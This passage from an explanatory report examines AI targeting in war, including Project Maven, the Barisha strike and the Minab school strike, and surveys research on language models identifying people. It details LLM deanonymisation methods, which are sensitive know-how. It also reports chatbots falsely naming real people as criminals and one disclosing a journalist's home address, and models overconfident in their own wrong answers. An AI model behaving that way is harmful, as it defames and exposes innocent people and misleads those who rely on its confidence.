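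Project Maven is the US military's main AI targeting programme. Unlike Lavender, which scored people, Maven mostly finds objects and places, and the deadliest mistake linked to it so far involved a building.

### From drone video to a target list

Maven began with object detection. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how contractors trained algorithms on vast numbers of drone and satellite images and videos. The military then ran the algorithms on new footage to mark what looked like enemy vehicles or people.

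The Maven Smart System, built by the American data company Palantir, combines these detections with radar, satellite images and written reports on one screen, and helps to propose and rank targets. (Google was the programme's first big technology partner but left in 2018 after protests.) According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said they had used the system in the 2026 war against Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

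Pentagon data published in 2024 suggest that detection was the weak point. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects overall and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. The software may have improved since. These percentages also don't distinguish between vehicles Maven missed and harmless ones it marked as military, though only the second mistake puts a civilian on a target list.

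Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's language model Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Both could be true, since a point of interest may become a target once an officer approves it. But the military struck roughly 1,000 targets that day, so some reports may have credited Claude with the whole system's output.

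### The Barisha strike

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two farm workers were driving their friend Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press.

Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected the men's vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand.

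The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. After the American broadcaster NPR investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

A test of the software's accuracy would count the detection as correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. The fatal mistake was treating the people inside as a threat, and nothing in the published account suggests that Maven had any information about who they were. Without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. A better detector can therefore put more civilians in danger if the people using it do not also get better at telling civilians from fighters.

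The commander also had to protect soldiers on the ground, and a real attacker in an unnoticed vehicle could have killed them. That is a good reason to want such vehicles detected, but it makes the judgement that follows detection more important.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One case can't show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. Shabibi tried to answer that question with Airwars' records from Somalia, where Maven arrived at a base used by US special forces in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

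| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about nine in 64 to just over 30 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

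If Maven worked as intended, strikes should have increased, because its purposes included finding more targets and attacking them sooner. But the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017, according to The Intercept (2020), President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors.

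Any of these changes could have raised the death toll without AI. In Pakistan, civilian deaths had fallen after the Obama administration adopted the near-certainty standard, so it is plausible that they would rise in Somalia once Trump dropped it. Monthly figures might show whether the increase began in March 2017 or in December, when Maven arrived, but they could not establish whether AI contributed, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

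Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, is justified. If the software had made strikes much more precise, deaths per strike would probably have fallen. The looser rules could have hidden an improvement, but Maven's advocates would need other data to show it.

Manson reports that Maven's early models also had a detection accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions, though these figures aren't specific to Somalia. The developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars.

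### A school on an old military site

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the attack from local interviews and news reports. The school had announced that it was closing because of the war, but parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children. After the first missile, the principal and a teacher led a group of pupils to the prayer room, but the second missile hit that area too.

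Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Michigan Public carried an NPR report of at least 165 deaths, and Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* attributes the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, to Iranian state media. Other reports gave 168 as the total for children and adults combined, so the 182 may count some adults twice.

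The lower death tolls are better supported. At first, rescuers could not identify about 40% of the bodies. In April, after DNA tests and further investigation, the local prosecutor reduced the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

The Americans had meant to attack a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had once included the school building. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from the base. A wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Satellite pictures later showed separate entrances, blue and pink walls and a sports field.

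The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as a military target when it passed the data to US Central Command, which runs the war. Officers there used the outdated data to set the missiles' coordinates. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

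The officers who approved targets had other chances to catch the mistake. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify it with newer satellite images or data. Cohen reports that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. According to two sources, senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform.

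A basic check of each target would have been feasible. Spending ten minutes on a recent satellite image of each of the first day's 1,000 or so targets would have taken about 167 hours, a day's work for 21 analysts. The DIA and the agency that supplies satellite images have dozens, and perhaps hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional headquarters. A ten-minute check would not expose every mistake, but analysts can recognise a painted playground more easily than a militant.

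### What AI contributed

In March, officials familiar with the inquiry's preliminary findings told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They blamed a human failure to check information in wartime. A similar failure occurred in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

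The later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), attributed a larger role to AI. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the school site as a target and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. The system had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. According to Erfan's summary, some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

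Bloomberg's account fits the warnings Cohen describes if they came from another part of the targeting software, or if they were about the age of the data in general and staff expected Maven to flag the specific contradiction. In that case, commanders were ignoring one warning while their staff relied on Maven to produce another.

The DIA's database already contained the false label, and Maven passed it on. Neither account suggests that AI invented the label. As with repeated watchlist entries, an officer who saw the building in both the database and Maven's list had only one source for it.

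Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the attack, so it is impossible to say how much of the failure came from overtrust in Maven and how much from the loss of people whose job was to look for schools.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers missed. Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed in February, but the new function suggests the earlier design lacked a useful check.

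Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). No published evidence shows that Claude handled the record for the school. If it did, the public does not know whether it only summarised the DIA's label, ranked the site or had access to images that contradicted the label.

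### Stale data

A stale record was correct when someone made it but became false as the world changed. Suppose that every entry in a target database starts out accurate and that 2% of the buildings change use each year (an invented rate). After ten years without checks, about 18% of the entries would be wrong (1 − 0.98^10). Better image recognition or more careful matching would not help an agency that never compared the old entries with new images.

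Records about people also become outdated. The FBI left people on the terrorist watchlist for years after closing their cases, and Israeli officers said that phones in Gaza passed from militants to their relatives faster than the software could track them. Phones and addresses probably change hands much more often than naval buildings become schools.

The Minab strike is strong evidence that a false label can survive for years in a military database and that rapid review can fail to catch it. Because the military was attacking a building and nobody had mistaken the pupils for particular militants, the strike is not evidence of how accurately AI identifies people, such as how often Maven or Claude confuses two people with similar names or wrongly describes someone as a fighter.

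Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could prevent a similar strike if they compare old records with recent images or search systems like the one that held the 2019 note. If they only test whether the main database is internally consistent, the same target could pass verification again.

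### The unpublished inquiry

An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible.

The third stage is a fuller review of all the intelligence, usually by the DIA, but by early July nobody had ordered one. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the Pentagon had replaced the review with an independent inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command, because the first stages had already shown that the case needed a thorough investigation.

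The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since. The official attributed the delay to the need for further examination, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections. Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked Hegseth to give a release date by 26 October. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reported on 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

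A UN fact-finding mission has concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The detailed accounts of what went wrong inside the Pentagon still come mostly from anonymous officials. Reporting by several news organisations and satellite pictures support the main claim, that the military used outdated information. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much has less support and is harder for outsiders to test. Officials might also find it convenient to blame software for decisions that commanders made.

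### Speed, staffing and the September hearing

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. If software can prepare a target list in minutes, an army can use fewer people or give the same people more time to examine doubtful cases. Faster analysis could also protect civilians if it helped officers notice that a building had become a school. Palantir says Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

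These benefits depend on what commanders do with the time they save. At Minab they seem to have used that time to attack more targets. The Pentagon has not published figures comparing civilian deaths from strikes planned with Maven to those from comparable strikes planned without it.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The number of strikes alone does not prove this, because many officers work at once and can examine targets long before a war begins. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but 50 reviewers on duty around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each. Stronger evidence for the witnesses' concern is that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence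 was old, when the officers approving targets should have stopped to check its age.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, made a related criticism to O'Connor. He said that one design flaw can cause outsized problems because software now does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. He also argued that leaders had confused the pace of attacks with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling the White House that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted, but the war continued.

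Larry Lewis, who studies civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such deaths often follow from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up the error. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine makes the decision than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

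The Pentagon is making Maven a permanent programme, which secures its use across the armed forces. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments discussed at the UN in November, would probably not restrict Maven, because the UN's working definition covers weapon systems that both select and strike a target. Maven recommends targets, and people carry out the strikes.

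## How accurately language models identify people

Published accuracy figures for Maven measure how well it detects objects, not how well it tells people apart. The best evidence on how well language models identify people comes from civilian tests, where researchers know the right answers and can count the mistakes. Depending on the test, the model has to identify a person from their writing, a photograph or a name.

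### Naming the people behind online accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could name people who post under invented usernames. They used an AI agent, a model that can search the web and choose its own next steps. They gave the agent a description of someone based on their posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and it either named the person or declined to answer.

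The researchers chose 338 users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their real identities were known. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the descriptions. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest, which gave it a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each search cost between $1 and $4 and did work that could take a human investigator hours.

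Most people who post under a pseudonym would be harder to identify than these users, who had made their identities public and so had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed. The descriptions also kept clues such as universities and the names of colleagues, and every user had a public LinkedIn page for the agent to find.

The researchers ran the agent on three smaller groups as well:

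| Group | People | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Scientists in published interviews | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% |

The scientists had spoken to Anthropic, which removed some identifying details before publishing the transcripts. Nobody had a list of the correct identities, so the researchers judged the agent's answers themselves and could not fully verify the result.

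Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for ordinary users, but argue that wrong names should not become more common, because a well-calibrated system will abstain when a profile is vague. The agent abstained on 26 of the 36 career-advice users, whose posts were mostly generic. But precision can fall even if wrong names do not become more common. If the agent named the wrong person for 7% of users, as on Hacker News, and the right person for only 25%, as in the career-advice group, its precision would be about 77%.

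### Where the errors enter

An agent that searches the open web is hard to study because nobody can see how much of its success comes from the search engine, so the researchers also built a system with fixed steps. A language model summarises someone's posts, and software compares the summary with those of all the candidates to produce a shortlist. A model then picks the most likely person on the shortlist. The system scores its confidence in that choice and abstains if the score is below a threshold.

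The summary can introduce false facts. In a test with film fans, for example, the model often had to guess from the tone of a comment how highly someone rated a film. The shortlist can also leave out the right person. In another test, the researchers split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two halves, a year apart, and asked the system to match them. The right person was among the top 15 candidates about 80% of the time. For the other 20% of users, the model had to choose among 15 wrong people who all resembled the target, as a detective does when a face search returns only lookalikes.

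When the researchers mixed users who had a match with an equal number who had none, ranking them by their best similarity score separated the two groups barely better than chance. Having a language model compare the details of proposed matches was a much better way to tell which were right.

People who write more are easier to identify. At 90% precision, the system found 3% of film fans who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The number of candidates had a smaller effect. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. The best older method, which compared lists of skills, employers and cities, found about 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues project that their system would still find 27% of people among 100 million candidates, but this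 extrapolates to a pool a thousand times larger than any they tested.

### People who are not in the database

In nearly all of these tests, the right answer was there to find. An investigator seldom knows that. The author of an anonymous threat may not be among the suspects on file, and the correct response is then to name nobody. Lermen and colleagues give a formula that covers both situations:

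precision = π*T* ÷ (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the share of searches in which the right person is in the database. In those searches, *T* is the chance that the system names the right person (its recall) and *M* is the chance that it names someone else. *F* is the chance that it names somebody when the right person is not in the database.

The Hacker News test gives *T* = 0.67 and *M* = 0.07. It cannot give *F*, because everyone in it had a match. The table shows what precision would be for three assumed values of *F*:

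| Searches with a true match (π) | *F* = 5% | *F* = 1% | *F* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| 10% | 56% | 81% | 89% |
| 1% | 12% | 39% | 80% |

The base-rate problem applies here too, but its severity depends on how reliably the system abstains. In an investigation where one search in a hundred has a true match, two systems with identical scores on the Hacker News test could have precisions of 12% and 80%, and a buyer who saw only those scores could not tell which was more precise.

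### One match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, their system would find at least 9% of those matches at 90% precision. They calculated this figure by estimating *T*, *M* and *F* from about 5,000 Reddit users who had a match and 5,000 who had none, then putting the estimates into the formula with π = 0.0001. They did not run searches with matches that rare.

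In a million searches, 100 would have a true match, and the system would find nine of them. For 90% precision, it could make only one wrong identification, so *F* could be no more than about one in a million.

A sample of 5,000 people without a match is far too small to measure such a rate. If the system gave a wrong name for just one of them, *F* would be 0.02%, and precision could be no higher than 33% even if the system found every true match. The 9% figure must therefore come from a threshold so strict that the system named nobody in the unmatched sample. But with zero errors in 5,000 searches, the true *F* could still be as high as about 0.06%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million searches would produce about 600 wrong names and nine right ones, so precision would be 1.5%.

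For the same reason, the reported recall levels off at around 9% as matches become rarer. Once the estimate of *F* is zero, π cancels out of the formula.

The researchers acknowledge that these estimates vary widely when matches are rare, and they present their broader claim about such settings as a conjecture. They left out their strongest system, whose results they could not recalculate this way. The 9% figure may be right, but the data are consistent both with a system that is right 90% of the time and with one that is right 2% of the time. Showing that *F* is below one in a million would take about three million searches for people who are not in the database, with no wrong names.

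### Comparing faces

A user can show a language model two photographs and ask whether they are of the same person. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested more than 20 freely available models this way in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*. On a standard set of photographs from the web, the best model was wrong 6.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a dedicated face recognition system. On a set that included photographs of the same person taken 30 years apart, its error rate rose to 34%, compared with 2% for the dedicated system. Several models did no better than chance. Licence terms on the photographs prevented the researchers from testing commercial models.

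Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, asked models for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects true matches. Both studies used a collection of photographs designed to reveal differences between ethnic groups:

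| Error rate | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, yes or no | 39.6% | 34.5% | 23.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, score from 0 to 100 | 39.6% | 24.4% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| FaceLLM-8B, score from 0 to 100 | 35.3% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 29.1% |
| Dedicated system | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The first two rows are for the same model. It made the fewest mistakes on Caucasian faces when it answered yes or no, and did best on Asian faces when it gave scores. The two measures are not identical, but the change suggests that a question's wording and the choice of threshold can affect which group the model makes more errors on.

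The equal error rates also understate the gap between groups, because each group has its own threshold, while a real system would normally use one for everyone. The figures that Öztürk and colleagues report imply that, with a single threshold, FaceLLM-8B, a model trained specifically on faces, would accept about 60% of pairs of strangers as the same person in the worst-affected group and 13% in the least affected.

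On a second collection, which had many more pictures of each person, FaceLLM-8B's overall error rate was only 5.1%. Five of the eight models had their highest error rate on Caucasian people in this collection, whereas all eight had their highest on African people in the first. A police force therefore could not learn from one test which group to protect from a model's mistakes. A model can also have similar error rates across groups because it performs badly for everyone. The model with the most even results on the first collection was guessing almost at random.

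These were small models, and newer ones do better. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, tested Google's Gemma 4 on 200,000 pairs of web photographs. Its equal error rate was 1.3%, compared with 5.6% for the best of three dedicated systems. But at a much stricter threshold, which accepted only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers as a match, Gemma missed 21% of true matches and the dedicated systems missed about 6%.

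The strict threshold matters for searching a database because accepting 1.3% of strangers would produce about 130 false matches among 10,000 people. Gemma's scores were also coarse. The models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05 from 0 to 1, so many pairs shared the same score and no threshold could separate them. Combining several models lowered the equal error rate to 1.1%, but the combination missed 31% of true matches at the strict threshold.

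Gemma's advantage at the looser threshold may not be real. The dedicated systems missed about 6% of true matches at both strict thresholds, even though one was ten times stricter than the other. In the 2025 benchmark, a dedicated system was right 99.8% of the time on pairs from the same photograph collection. The misses may have occurred because the software preparing the photographs cropped some of them to the wrong face, whereas the language models were given the whole picture. The photographs have also been public for years, and Estrada-Real and colleagues note that the language models may have been trained on them.

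Researchers can also ignore a model's words and compare its internal representations of the two photographs, as dedicated systems do. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 41 models that handle images. In the best result it highlights, a model found 96.8% of true matches while wrongly accepting 1% of strangers. That error rate is still far too high for searching a large database.

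Unlike a dedicated system, a language model can explain its answer, but the explanation may not help anyone spot a mistake. Gemma gave two strangers a score of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. The description was specific and fitted the pictures, because the two people did look alike, as the wrong person from a face search usually does. In crowded photographs, models sometimes compared the wrong faces, and an explanation could then expose the error by describing the wrong person.

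### Comparing names

Language models have done better at telling similar names apart. Banks must check customers and payments against sanctions lists, such as the US Treasury list that TransUnion's software wrongly linked to Sergio Ramirez. Banks' software usually counts how many letters two names share. This "fuzzy matching" catches misspellings but also flags many innocent customers, whom staff then have to review.

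*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a study by two Federal Reserve Board staff members, compared fuzzy matching with language models from four developers. For each entry, the researchers created an obvious match, an obvious mismatch and two harder cases. For example, "Havin Bank Ltd" is the same company as "Havin Bank Limited", but "Haven Banking Co." is not. A program that counts letters has trouble with such cases, while a language model has learned that "Ltd" means "Limited" and that a changed vowel can mean a different bank.

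On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true matches. The gain remained even though the researchers had standardised common abbreviations to help the fuzzy methods. Smaller models did nearly as well, with 80% fewer false positives. This is good evidence that a language model can reduce one long-standing source of error without missing more of the real targets.

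Even so, the study provides little evidence about people's names, because it compared only organisation names (260) and street addresses (429). It left out individuals because the sanctions list contains so many phonetic spellings of their names. All the entries came from ten countries that use the Roman alphabet, but the most common languages on the list include Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. OpenAI's GPT-4o also wrote the harder variants, so they may be tidier than the errors in real bank records.

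Half the pairs in the test were true matches, but almost none of the pairs a bank screens are. Suppose a bank's old software raises 1,000 false alerts for every real one. If the improvements in the test carried over in full, the language model would cut the false alerts to 80 and raise precision from 0.1% to about 1.4%. The bank would save a lot of work and hundreds of customers would avoid a delay, but almost every remaining alert would still concern an innocent person.

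Speed is a smaller obstacle. The larger models took about half a second per comparison, more than 10,000 times as long as fuzzy matching. But sending them only the doubtful cases cut the total time by 45% without reducing accuracy.

Comparing names cannot distinguish between two people who have the same one. *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), by OpenSanctions, an organisation that compiles sanctions data, describes experiments that use details about a person's life instead. When asked which Stephen they mean, people are more likely to mention the school he went to than his tax number. A model that can read such details could clear a customer whose life plainly differs from the suspect's, but only if it has accurate details about both people.

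### Whether a model knows when it is wrong

A reviewer with hundreds of possible matches could save time by checking only those the model rated with low confidence. This works only if the model gives wrong matches lower confidence than correct ones.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. It graded the replies with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that is 95% sure scores 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Someone who guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average.

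The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's more recent models, so newer models are not necessarily better at assessing their own answers. Within the same generation, larger models did better than smaller ones.

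A small model's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

Part of the problem seems to be that models favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated their confidence in answers that appeared to come from either themselves or the user. In the clearest cases, their confidence in a wrong answer was close to 0% when it seemed to be the user's and up to 60% when it seemed to be their own. A reviewer might therefore get a more accurate rating by presenting the model's proposed match as someone else's suggestion, although the study did not test this for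 identifying people.

A small experiment did ask models about people. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three students' handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, in typed form. The models had to match the answers to the writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal and the older man's was mostly about ice hockey. Guessing would get a third of the matches right:

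| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The most accurate model was less confident than four of the others, and the least accurate was the most confident. For five of the six models, answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right. Most of the weaker models' mistakes followed the stereotype that formal writing comes from adults. DeepSeek attributed the boy's answer to an adult 90% of the time.

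The list of possible writers also helped. When Lee removed it and asked for an age, Claude's success rate on the boy's answer fell from 92% to 26%, and three models never guessed within three years of his age. A test that supplies a short list of candidates can therefore make a model look much better at judging strangers than it is. The experiment used only three texts, chosen because they defied expectations, so it cannot show how often models misjudge writers in general.

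A confidence score can rank matches well without being a true probability, so these findings are consistent with the success of Lermen and colleagues, who used a language model's confidence scores to decide when to abstain. At 99% precision, their system matched 45% of LinkedIn profiles to the right Hacker News account, compared with 4% using similarity scores alone. The researchers knew all the right answers, so they could find the threshold that gave 99% precision, whatever score that turned out to be. An investigator can do the same only with a set of solved cases, and if every solved case has a true match, the threshold will be too low for searches in which most people have no match.

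## False and merged personal records produced by language models

A language model can also introduce errors into someone's record when its task isn't to identify anyone. Suppose a police officer asks one to summarise everything on file about a man named James Reid. The model might mistranslate a phone call he made in Spanish, give a date that appears nowhere in the file, or add a conviction that belongs to another James Reid. It might also turn "a neighbour thought she may have seen him near the house" into "Reid was at the house", omitting that the claim came from a neighbour who was unsure.

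Mixing up the two Reids is a case of mistaken identity, while the other errors attach wrong labels to the right man. The officer will struggle to spot any of them, because a false sentence in a summary reads as smoothly as a true one, and the officer wanted the summary so as not to have to read the file.

### People whom chatbots accused of crimes

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an indigenous community north of Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Muskoka Radio's *Ashley MacIsaac's $1.5 Million Fight Against AI Defamation* (2026) reports that members of the public had complained after seeing Google's AI Overview, a machine-written summary shown with search results. The summary falsely said he had been convicted of sexual assault and other offences. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton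 fiddler* reports that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland.

A search engine produces such a summary by finding relevant web pages, which a language model then condenses. If the pages concern two people, the model has to assign each fact to the right person. An ordinary list of results keeps each article separate, usually with a home town or a photograph that would help a reader notice the mismatch, but a merged summary can leave those details out. The concert's organisers needed to check whose convictions the summary described. They already had the right musician in mind, so checking his identity more carefully would not have helped.

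The First Nation publicly apologised to MacIsaac. In February 2026 he sued Google for defamation in an Ontario court, as MacDonald's *Alleged defamation* describes. He is seeking $1.5 million.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The privacy group noyb, which took up his case in 2025, searched newspaper archives and other sources and found no real events behind the story, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. ChatGPT therefore does not seem to have attributed another person's crimes to him. The model may have continued a familiar pattern from crime reports in its training data, but that is a guess.

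The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that the answer also correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children. In an investigator's file, such details would make the accusation more dangerous, because an officer who checked them would correctly conclude that the text was about Holmen and might then trust the rest.

Holmen complained to Norway's data protection authority and asked it to fine OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). ChatGPT later stopped repeating the story, which noyb attributed to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet (heise online, *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*). Searching can replace an invented life story with real web pages, but it doesn't prevent mistakes like the one about MacIsaac, which came from a search product.

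In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a journalist in Germany, looked himself up on Microsoft's Copilot by name and location because he wanted to know what the chatbot made of his articles. It described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) traces the error to his years of reporting on trials. His name often appeared beside descriptions of crimes, and the model wrongly presented him as the perpetrator.

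SKYNET's analysts made a similar mistake about Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whose phone movements resembled a courier's. Lawyers, interpreters and aid workers also appear often in documents about militants, and a model that treats people mentioned alongside a crime as its perpetrators would put all of them at risk.

Copilot also supplied Bernklau's full address, his telephone number and, on request, a route to his home, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. The authorities rejected his criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations. After a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but Copilot produced them again a few days later.

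A language model's false claim about a person's criminal record is harder to correct than a false entry in an ordinary database, where a clerk can change one field. The model has no such field, because what it learned in training is spread across billions of numbers. When the privacy group noyb asked OpenAI to correct someone's date of birth, the company replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking leaves the model unchanged, so a differently worded question may bring the error back.

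Holmen and Bernklau found their false records by looking themselves up, and MacIsaac learned of his when the concert's organisers confronted him. A person with a false record in a police or intelligence system cannot look it up. These three cases are too few to show how common such mistakes are.

### Mistranslations and an exam list

The most detailed account of these errors in intelligence work comes from Israel. In the longer version of their 2025 Associated Press investigation, Mednick and colleagues describe two mistakes that nearly put innocent people on target lists.

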